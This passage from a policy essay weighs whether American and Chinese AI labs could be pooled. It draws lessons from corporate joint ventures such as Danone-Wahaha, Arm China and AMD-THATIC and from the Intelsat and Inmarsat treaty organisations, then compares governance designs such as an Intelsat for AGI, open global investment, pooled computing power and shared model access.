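Studies of individual companies find smaller effects, partly because they measure what a venture added for a particular firm. Jiang and colleagues matched official records of ventures to company accounts and patents from 1998 to 2007. Because foreigners picked partners that were already larger, more productive and more inventive than other firms, the study followed the same companies before and after they formed a venture. On average, the Chinese partner produced about 7 per cent more from the same workers and equipment, and applied for about 5 per cent more patents. With a different statistical method, the estimated productivity gain was 15 per cent.

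Choi and colleagues compared 176 Chinese companies that formed a first joint venture with similar companies that never did. Four years later, the Chinese partners' sales were 27 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Their patents had also become more like those of the foreign partner, which suggests that they were learning from it and had not simply gained money or prestige.

Knowledge also reached companies outside the ventures. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, when ventures' share of an industry's sales rose by ten percentage points, other Chinese firms in that industry became about 9 per cent more productive. After China joined the WTO, the increase was about 15 per cent, and suppliers to the ventures also gained.

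*China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the same research, suggests why the Chinese partners gained less than one might expect. A foreign company wants its venture to succeed, so it brings in good technology, and the ventures were about 30 per cent more productive than other Chinese firms. But the foreign company has no reason to help its partner's own business, and may try to keep its methods inside the venture. The summary also reports that Chinese companies learned about as much from factories that foreigners owned outright as from joint ventures.

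#### Engines, fuel and people

Bai and colleagues studied what Chinese carmakers learned from their joint ventures, using surveys by the research company J.D. Power that recorded faults and drivers' ratings for nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. BMW's venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance made cars with excellent engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW made fuel-efficient cars. If the Chinese partners were learning from their ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's should have been relatively fuel-efficient.

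The cars did show this pattern, but sharing a venture accounted for only 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the partners' own cars, beyond what any Chinese carmaker could learn from foreign carmakers operating in China. Fault rates in Chinese models fell by more than 75 per cent over the period, and most of that drop would probably have happened without shared ownership.

Workers seem to have taken much of the knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Bai and colleagues traced careers on LinkedIn and found 4,099 people who had moved between car companies, 617 of them from a venture to a Chinese firm. Partners also learned more when they bought parts from the same suppliers as the venture. Ventures rarely transferred patents formally. A treaty that listed every patent and file a lab had to share would therefore not cover one of the main ways carmakers learned from each other.

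Learning can also fail when everybody wants it to succeed. In a 2023 version of their paper, Bai and colleagues describe NUMMI, a California factory that GM and Toyota shared from 1984 to 2010. GM's executives tried for more than two decades to spread Toyota's production methods to their other American plants, but largely failed.

*Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) points out that foreign companies usually transferred technology over several years after arriving, and that some were reluctant to transfer all of it. In the paper's model, partners who care more about future profits can sustain a larger transfer. A carmaker could release its methods slowly and stop if its partner misbehaved, but a lab that handed over its model weights on the first day would give up that protection.

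### What foreign companies earned

GM sold more than 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe, and its share of the ventures' profits was then around $2 billion a year. Volkswagen's share of the operating profit from its Chinese ventures reached €5.2 billion in 2015. Both companies handed over technology and earned large profits in return for a long time.

Foreign carmakers earned much less from their joint ventures once Chinese carmakers caught up. Volkswagen's share of the profit from its ventures had fallen to €1.7 billion by 2024, and GM announced more than $5 billion of charges on its Chinese business that year. What the foreign companies had taught their partners was not the main cause. BYD, which overtook Volkswagen as China's best-selling car brand in 2023, is one of seven carmakers that Bai and colleagues classed as having no link to a joint venture.

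Prescott argues that the bargain was attractive partly because the Chinese partner received rights to the technology only inside China. SAIC, GM's partner, could not use it to sell the same cars in the United States. When a Chinese and a foreign company jointly owned a Chinese patent, the Chinese company's name almost never appeared on a matching patent abroad. Even so, he estimates that foreign companies invested less in new ideas because China would take a share, leaving advanced countries with about 5 per cent less technology by 2010 than they would have had without the policy.

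Companies that formed ventures could also harm competitors at home. Choi and colleagues found that in industries with more foreign investment in China, American firms had slower growth in sales, jobs and research spending. They then used an economic model to ask what would have happened if Washington had banned American companies from forming ventures in China from 1999:

| | Effect of a ban from 1999 |
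|---|---|
| Profits of leading American firms | 22% lower |
| Profits of smaller American firms | 4.9% higher |
| American real wages | 2.9% higher |
| American welfare | 1.2% higher |
| Chinese welfare | 10.3% lower |

Welfare here means the value of a permanent change in what people consume. In this simplified two-country model, the ban would have made leading firms poorer but the United States as a whole slightly richer. Companies that decide to share technology are assumed to ignore the losses this will cause their competitors.

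The effect of a ban on joint ventures changes as the gap between the countries narrows. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) estimates that a ban beginning in 2025 would make Americans 0.7 per cent worse off, because China had less left to learn by then. This is a point in favour of pooling AI labs. The best openly available Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, so a Chinese partner would gain less from American secrets than a Chinese carmaker did in 1994. But the paper's economic model measures consumption and leaves out military power, where a lead of a few months might matter a great deal.

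### Danone and Wahaha

Danone, a French food company, owned 51 per cent of its Chinese ventures and still lost control of them. It had formed them in 1996 with Wahaha, a drinks maker in Hangzhou, and a Hong Kong investment bank. When the bank failed, Danone took over its stake, which gave it the majority. Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, chaired the ventures and ran them day to day.

1. Wahaha agreed to transfer its trademark to the ventures, but China's trademark office did not approve the transfer. In 1999 the partners signed a licence to use the brand instead.
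2. Zong and his associates set up other companies, outside the ventures, that sold similar drinks under the Wahaha name.
3. Danone objected. In December 2006 Zong agreed to sell it 51 per cent of these companies for 4 billion yuan, but then changed his mind.
4. In 2007 Danone began arbitration in Stockholm and sued companies linked to Zong's family in California. Zong resigned as chairman, and Wahaha's staff and distributors publicly took his side.
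5. That December, arbitrators in Hangzhou ruled that the trademark belonged to Wahaha.
6. In September 2009 Danone agreed to sell its 51 per cent to Wahaha, reportedly for about €300 million.

Danone had enough votes to replace the chairman, but a new chairman could not have made the distributors work with him or given the ventures the brand. Zong said that Danone had already received about twice its investment in dividends. If so, the ventures were a good investment for Danone even though the partnership failed.

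A pooled lab could fail in a similar way if DeepSeek's founder ran both the joint project and a private company that did the same research. A rival model that the company used only internally would be much harder to notice than the rival drinks, which Danone could see in shops.

### Arm China

Arm, a British company owned by SoftBank of Japan, designs the processors in almost every smartphone and licenses the designs to chip makers. In 2018 it sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business to a group of investors for $775 million and kept 49 per cent. Allen Wu headed the new company, Arm China.

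In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss Wu, accusing him of conflicts of interest, including one involving a private investment fund. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed in office. The foreign and Chinese investors agreed that he should go and together held a large majority of the shares, but they could not remove him.

Wu had the company seal. A Chinese company stamps its contracts and official documents with a registered seal, and the stamp generally binds the company. Wu was also the joint venture's legal representative, the person the authorities recognise as acting for it. The board would normally have needed documents stamped with the seal to register a replacement, and Wu refused to give it up. Meanwhile, he kept running the company and dismissed some executives who opposed him.

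This lasted almost two years. In March 2022 Arm moved its stake in Arm China to a company that SoftBank controlled. The next month the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative, and Arm China obtained a new seal. When Arm listed in New York in 2023, it warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China, which had brought in about 24 per cent of Arm's revenue in the previous financial year.

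Arm could have pressured Wu by withholding its new designs, but that would have endangered much of its own income. The partners in an AI project could be in the same position if one manager held the administrator accounts or the cryptographic keys to the models. The board could quickly vote to dismiss that manager, but it would still have to recover the accounts or keys.

### AMD and THATIC

The US government ended the cooperation between AMD and its Chinese partner, though the two companies got on well. In 2016 AMD, an American chip maker that had lost $660 million the year before, agreed to license processor technology to THATIC, an investment company whose backers included the supercomputer maker Sugon. AMD was to receive $293 million and royalties on later sales.

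The partners used two companies because the technology was sensitive and AMD's rights to it depended partly on an agreement with Intel. AMD had formal control of the first, with a 51 per cent stake. That company kept the licensed technology and arranged for factories to make the chips. THATIC held 70 per cent of the second, which gave it formal control of the company that designed the chips and sold them in China.

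The first chips appeared in 2018 and closely resembled AMD's server processors. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put THATIC, Sugon and both ventures on its Entity List, which bars American companies from sending controlled technology to listed organisations without a licence. The department was worried that Sugon's supercomputers had military uses. AMD said it had been telling American officials about the deal since 2015 and that they had not objected.

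AMD stopped helping, since its 51 per cent stake did not let it avoid the order. But THATIC kept the designs it had received and engineers who understood them. It later renamed itself Hygon, developed further generations of the chips, listed in Shanghai in 2022 and sold about 9 billion yuan of products in 2024. The US government could stop new transfers, but it acted too late to prevent THATIC from learning how to make a competitive processor.

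Four years passed between AMD's first briefing of American officials and the ban, with a presidential election in between. A new government could similarly withdraw a pooled lab's permission after the partners had already exchanged most of what they knew.

### TikTok's American venture

In January 2026 ByteDance had to share ownership of TikTok's American business, roughly as foreign carmakers had shared ownership of their businesses in China. An American law of April 2024 required ByteDance to sell the business or have the app removed from American app stores. The law allowed Chinese and other "foreign adversary" owners to keep less than 20 per cent.

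ByteDance moved part of the business into a new joint venture and kept 19.9 per cent. Three investors took 15 per cent each: the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that also invested in OpenAI. Most of the rest went to companies connected with ByteDance's existing investors. Most of the seven directors are American, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is also on the board.

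The partners divided control by function. The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, while Oracle oversees security. ByteDance's companies kept advertising, online shopping and the links between TikTok in America and the rest of the world.

ByteDance is legally a small minority owner, but it is still the largest shareholder and owns the technology that made TikTok popular. Bloomberg reported before the deal closed that ByteDance could receive about half of the American profits through its shares and licence fees. Some members of Congress asked whether the licence broke the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. Beijing also has a say, because its export controls cover such algorithms.

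Washington therefore changed the venture's ownership more than it changed who had the knowledge. That may be enough for a social media app if the Americans really can inspect and retrain the algorithm. Partners in a frontier lab would also need people who could build the next model, and they would not get those people by licensing the technology.

### Shares and control in the four cases

| Venture | Formal shares | Who had control in practice | Official decision that mattered |
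|---|---|---|---|
| Danone and Wahaha | Danone 51% | Zong, through the brand, staff and distributors | The trademark office did not approve the transfer |
| Arm China | Chinese-led investors 51%, Arm 49% | Wu, through the seal, for almost two years | Shenzhen registered a new representative |
| AMD and THATIC | AMD 51% of one company, THATIC 70% of the other | AMD over new technology, THATIC over what it had learned | The Commerce Department stopped further transfers |
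| TikTok in America | ByteDance 19.9% | American-led board over data, ByteDance over the original algorithm | Congress required a sale |

A majority of the shares was not enough to keep control in any of the first three cases. Control depended more on something else, such as a brand, a seal or an export licence, and a government office could often decide who got it. Two governments that each owned half of an AI lab would still need to agree on where to register it, whose courts would hear disputes and who would control access to it. If they registered it in Shenzhen or Delaware, one side's officials would have powers over the lab that the other side would not get from its shares.

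### From car factories to pooled labs

These four cases are a poor sample of joint ventures, because three became famous by going wrong and the fourth began with a threat. Successful ventures rarely make the news. Volkswagen and SAIC have worked together since 1984, and in 2024 they extended their agreement to 2040. They had different owners, came from countries with different political systems, and didn't fully trust each other with their plans, but both made money for decades. Goldstein and Salib could reasonably argue that profit would also keep the partners in OpenSeek together, if the lab's models earned enough.

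A joint venture between AI labs would still need a source of revenue. Foreign carmakers shared technology because Chinese customers were willing to buy their cars, and a venture was the only way to sell to them without paying enormous duties. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so access to that market could be a reward for an American lab. But Beijing would have to let Chinese companies, and perhaps government offices, depend on a partly American model.

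Volkswagen could also protect itself in ways that an American lab in OpenSeek could not. It decided which models to bring to Shanghai, did much of its research in Germany, and could sell cars in Europe without competing against the same models from SAIC. Goldstein and Salib's plan works only if the joint lab has the best AI model in the world and both countries can use it freely. In a car venture, equivalent terms would have required a company to give its partner its newest designs and the right to sell them everywhere, and few, if any, carmakers agreed to that.

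Military value makes this harder still. Washington intervened in the AMD venture even though it was worth only a few hundred million dollars and concerned one generation of processors. A frontier model that can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems would worry both governments far more. They might sign the agreement, as they never did for AMD, but each could still withdraw its export permissions when relations worsened.

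Joint ventures also seldom merged the parent companies. Danone gave up its share of the Wahaha ventures and remained one of the world's largest food companies, and AMD became far more valuable after its cooperation with THATIC ended. Owners whose whole business was their lab would have much more to lose, because if the project absorbed the lab, they would have no company outside it to return to.

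## Arrangements that do not require matching ownership

Governments could share AI without absorbing any lab. They could let each country choose who holds its share, hire a lab under contract, sell shares to foreigners, or pool only computing power or access to finished models. None of these arrangements requires American and Chinese labs to have similar owners. Two satellite organisations operated for decades without such a requirement, and one of them included both an American company and a Soviet state enterprise throughout the 1980s.

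### The signatory system

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. In most of these countries the state ran the telephones, but in the United States private companies did. The founders therefore wrote two agreements. Each government signed a treaty, then either signed a separate commercial agreement itself or chose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. The permanent version of this rule is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). Whoever signed the commercial agreement put up the money, held the country's share and received the income.

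Most governments chose their state telephone administration as their signatory, but the United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962 for this purpose. The US government invested nothing in it, according to COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994). But the president appointed three of its 15 directors, and the State Department gave it instructions on matters that might affect foreign policy. The American signatory was therefore private but not independent, though its partners could read the law that gave the government this influence.

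Congress created Comsat as a new company, so no owner had to hand over an existing one. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, had been planning its own satellite network, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares for AT&T and other carriers and half for the public, and the company raised $200 million from investors who chose to buy. AT&T lost the chance to build its own network but kept its existing business.

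Each signatory's share in Intelsat depended on how much it used the system. A signatory that accounted for a tenth of the traffic owned about a tenth of Intelsat, paid a tenth of its capital costs and received a tenth of the income it distributed. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, and Comsat's fell from 21.8 per cent in March 1993 to 20.2 per cent a year later. Shares also determined votes, but with limits that changed over time.

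| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Inmarsat from 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one member's votes | None, and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% for the United States | 40% | 25% in most cases |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The American votes plus 12.5% | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | More than half of the council, with two thirds of the votes |

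The United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes. It needed some European support to reach the extra 12.5 per cent required, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, and those three countries' votes were enough. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. It accepted this partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary, and the permanent agreement that followed reduced American power.

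Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It had 131 member countries by 1994. Competition from fibre-optic cables and other satellites later made a treaty organisation seem unnecessary, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

### Comsat and a Soviet state enterprise

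The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. According to the CIA, it would have received about 0.5 per cent of the votes in 1964, against 61 per cent for the United States. It also objected to the aim of a single global system, which seemed to threaten its own satellites. In 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, in which every member state had one vote.

The Soviet Union did join Inmarsat, which provided satellite communications for ships. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) used the same system of signatories and took effect in July 1979. Comsat signed for the United States, and Morsviazsputnik, a state enterprise under the merchant marine ministry, signed for the Soviet Union. China was also a founding member.

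Each government had to give its signatory suitable guidance and ensure that the signatory did not break the treaty, but was not liable for its commercial debts. This division would be useful to an AI project because Washington could answer for an American company's conduct without owning the company or paying its debts.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan five months after the Inmarsat convention took effect, and the United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics the following summer, but both countries stayed in the organisation. The Soviet share was to be 11 per cent of the initial capital, according to the French Senate. Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication* reports that it had risen to 14 per cent by the mid-1980s, when the American share was 23 per cent.

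The Soviet Union had a large merchant fleet but made few international telephone calls, so a formula that based votes on use gave it a real say in Inmarsat and almost none in Intelsat. The choice of formula would matter as much in an AI project. Votes based on computing power would favour the United States, while votes based on the number of people using the models might give China a meaningful share.

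### Why satellites were easier to share than research

A satellite carries a limited number of telephone circuits, and two callers cannot use the same circuit at once. Intelsat could therefore measure each member's use and charge for it. Members kept their own ground stations, and a member that left could not take a copy of the satellites.

Intelsat's members did not have to reveal their best technology. The organization bought its satellites from outside manufacturers through open tenders, and armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. Inmarsat's members had to tell it about plans for rival satellites, except those for national security. An equivalent exemption in an AI treaty would leave out the military projects that the other side feared most.

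The computing time needed to run a finished AI model resembles satellite capacity, because the partners could meter, divide and bill it. Research is different, because one engineer's use of a training method doesn't reduce what others can use, and an engineer who leaves still knows the method.

Suppose Washington created a Comsat for AI, and Beijing and the EU named as their signatories a state-owned company and EuroHPC JU, which buys Europe's public supercomputers. The three signatories could jointly buy data centres and rent computing time to their members, even though their owners had little in common. If they also did research together, staff from either the Chinese company or the new Comsat might pass on secrets.

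This project would not stop anyone from racing outside it either. An Intelsat member that planned a separate international system had to consult the others first, but they could only make recommendations. Members went on to build domestic and regional systems, and an AI lab could likewise consult its partners and then carry on racing outside the project.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts the model. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He thinks an international project to build it is probably feasible and desirable, but expects many details of his proposal to be wrong.

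The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes Washington would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to join.

| Who would hold the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
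| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it neither trains frontier models without permission nor attacks members. These countries would share half of the reserved equity equally and the other half according to population. They would also get restricted access to the project's models, while other countries would be excluded from all AI-related trade. Companies could own equity but not vote.

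The project would pool money and computing power but not the labs. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would own the resulting models. A contractor's shareholders would keep their shares, so nobody would have to buy them out. Competition between labs would also help, because if one lab refused the project's terms, another might accept them, as happened when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

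The United States could make ordinary decisions alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need more support, but Forethought's plan contains two versions of the rule. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

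This difference could decide who controls AGI. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, countries would hold the remaining 77 per cent. The United States' 52 per cent share would then carry 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds, so it could make even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Under the rule in the summary, it would still need the support of five other founders.

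China would have little influence under either version. Even if it bought all 23 per cent, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the equity and could outvote it on everything. A 23 per cent stake is far better than the 0.5 per cent the Soviet Union turned down in 1964, but Beijing might decline for the same reason.

The plan also includes protection against the United States. Half of the computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and each founder's leaders would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that reading them required the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would give America's allies more power than their 15 per cent of the equity suggests.

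Unlike the original Intelsat, the project would ban members from training a model with more than 10^27 calculations unless it approved and supervised the work. If Anthropic won the contract, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would need a competitor's customer to approve their largest training runs. Their private owners could not veto the treaty, but they could lobby against it and sue over the value they had lost.

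### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AI to companies and letting people worldwide buy shares in them. There could be several companies or only one, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp and imagines being based in the United States.

1. AGI Corp sells shares to private investors and foreign state funds, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country.
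2. It issues several classes of share. In his example, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B have 10 and Class C have 1,000.
3. Anyone can buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI can buy the others. Founders may receive Class C shares.
4. The host government regulates the company but promises not to seize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

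The countries therefore pool capital. Shareholders elect the directors, who make the business decisions, and the host government can still block a dangerous product. Bostrom argues that this arrangement is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.96 for ownership of a nationalised project and 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of shares worldwide. The improvement is modest, and most of the world's poor would still own nothing.

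Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the industry already roughly resembled his model, and Anthropic's listing has since brought it closer. But foreign shareholders would gain real power only if Anthropic's founders agreed, so the model still requires owners' consent, although they would give up less than in a takeover.

The model also depends on investors' trust that nobody will take their property. Bostrom calls the model geographically neutral, meaning that any capable country could host such a company. In China, though, investors would remember what happened to Ant and its founder. Even if a company whose foreign investors lack reliable protection doesn't count as an example of the model, Beijing would still need to find a way to win investors' trust.

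American protection has limits as well. Washington forced ByteDance to give up most of TikTok's American business, and it can block foreign investments on grounds of national security. A Chinese state fund with 15 per cent of AGI Corp would have to trust the government that did this. Bostrom suggests several safeguards:

- treaties that protect foreign investors
- data centres in several countries, which could seize them if Washington seized the rest
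- keys that let a group of countries, but no single one, switch off American data centres
- shares in the hands of powerful people at home, who would then oppose a seizure

The last of these needs no new technology or treaty, but it works only where rich shareholders can resist the state. For now, the model is better suited to allies who want a share of the profits than to rivals who fear for their security. Bostrom expects that China would continue its own projects, perhaps with less urgency, even if it invested heavily in American ones.

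### Designs that pool less

#### A new joint lab

Governments could found and jointly own a new lab, leaving the existing companies as they are. They would appoint its board and staff it with people who chose to apply, so they would not need the consent of those companies' shareholders. ITER, the fusion project, shows that the United States, China and Russia can share a new facility, though the project is many years behind schedule.

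Money would be the first difficulty. The United States, China and Europe would each have to pay nearly $24 billion to match what Anthropic alone has committed to spend in a single year. That is far more than the EU has committed to its AI gigafactories.

Bostrom, who compares his model with a "CERN for AGI", also doubts that such a lab could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. He thinks no joint lab that is currently feasible would be large enough to gain a commanding lead, so companies and national projects would keep competing with it.

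#### Pooled computing power

The partners could pool their chips and nothing else. Forethought's draft treaty lets members contribute goods and services instead of money, and a smaller agreement could consist only of such contributions. If the United States provided 50,000 chips, China 30,000 and Europe 20,000, each would keep its own chips and receive a proportional share of the computing time. If China used 40 per cent of the time instead of 30, it would pay the partners that used less than their shares, much as Intelsat's heavy users paid for capacity that others had financed.

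A board with a member from each side would set the prices and decide which work had priority. Private owners would have little reason to object, because a government without chips of its own could rent them from a cloud company like any other customer. The partners could also check contributions more easily than in any other design, by counting chips and metering hours.

But the host country could switch off the pool's chips in a dispute, and the US government would have to let Chinese engineers use chips that it does not let China buy. The pool would also lack people who know how to train a frontier model. If the pool only gave existing labs more computing power, it could speed up the AI race.

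#### Access to finished models

The labs could stay separate and each give the other side the right to use its finished models. An American lab would keep its weights and let Chinese users send questions to the model, and a Chinese lab would do the same for Americans. The owners would sign something like an ordinary sales contract, though American labs would worry that Chinese labs might train their own models on the answers.

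The lab would decide when a model was finished, and its government could end access, as Washington did for foreigners during the Fable 5 order. Users could easily confirm that they had access to a model, but not that it was the lab's best. Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint lab because they thought neither country would believe a promise to share the best model.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings in this table are judgements, and each assumes that governments adopt the design without adding other rules.

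| Design | Consent needed from private owners | Exposure to state influence | Ease of checking | Does racing outside it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory system | Little, if each signatory is new or already state-owned | High, but governments' powers over signatories can be public | Easy for money and use, hard for research | No, members only have to consult |
| Intelsat for AGI | A contract with one lab, but its competitors may sue | High, mainly from the United States | Fairly easy for large known data centres, hard for hidden ones | Among members, if the ban holds |
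| Open global investment | Founders must accept new investors and share power | Mainly from the host government | Easy for shares, hard for private influence | No, though rivals might slow down |
| New joint lab | None | High, through owners and staff | Easy for money, hard for leaks | No |
| Pooled computing power | None for public chips, a rental contract for private ones | Limited, but a host can switch off its chips | Easiest | No |
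| Access to finished models | A sales contract | Limited, but a government can cut off access | Easy for access, hard for quality | No |

The designs that restrict private owners least also do little to limit the race. Owners would probably agree to pool chips or share access to finished models because every lab would remain free to build a better model. Intelsat for AGI is the only design that stops training outside the joint project, and it does so by limiting what the labs' owners may do with their property.

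It avoids part of this trade-off because the owners don't have to transfer anything. One lab signs a contract voluntarily, and the law restrains the others. The American and Chinese governments have both found it easier to forbid something than to make a lab cooperate, so this arrangement suits them. American labs could challenge the ban in court, but they would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

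The ban only partly avoids the problem of unequal ownership, because it binds only members. If China refused to join and kept training, American labs would have a strong argument for lifting the ban. Forethought proposes shutting such countries out of trade in AI, but this would hurt China less the more chips and models it had of its own.

Intelsat kept its near-monopoly partly because the United States controlled the rockets that Western countries needed. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, Washington agreed only if the satellites would not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and was soon launching commercial satellites. Chip controls could similarly restrain outside labs for some years, while giving China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

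The United States and China could also combine a ban with one of the modest designs. Each would promise to stop its labs from training models above an agreed limit and would get access to the other's finished models as long as it complied. No lab would change owners, and neither government would have to hand over staff or secrets. Both would still need a reliable way to find hidden data centres, and their own labs would resist the limit. But the race would stop almost entirely because of the limit, and two governments that could agree on it and check it would have much less need to pool their labs.
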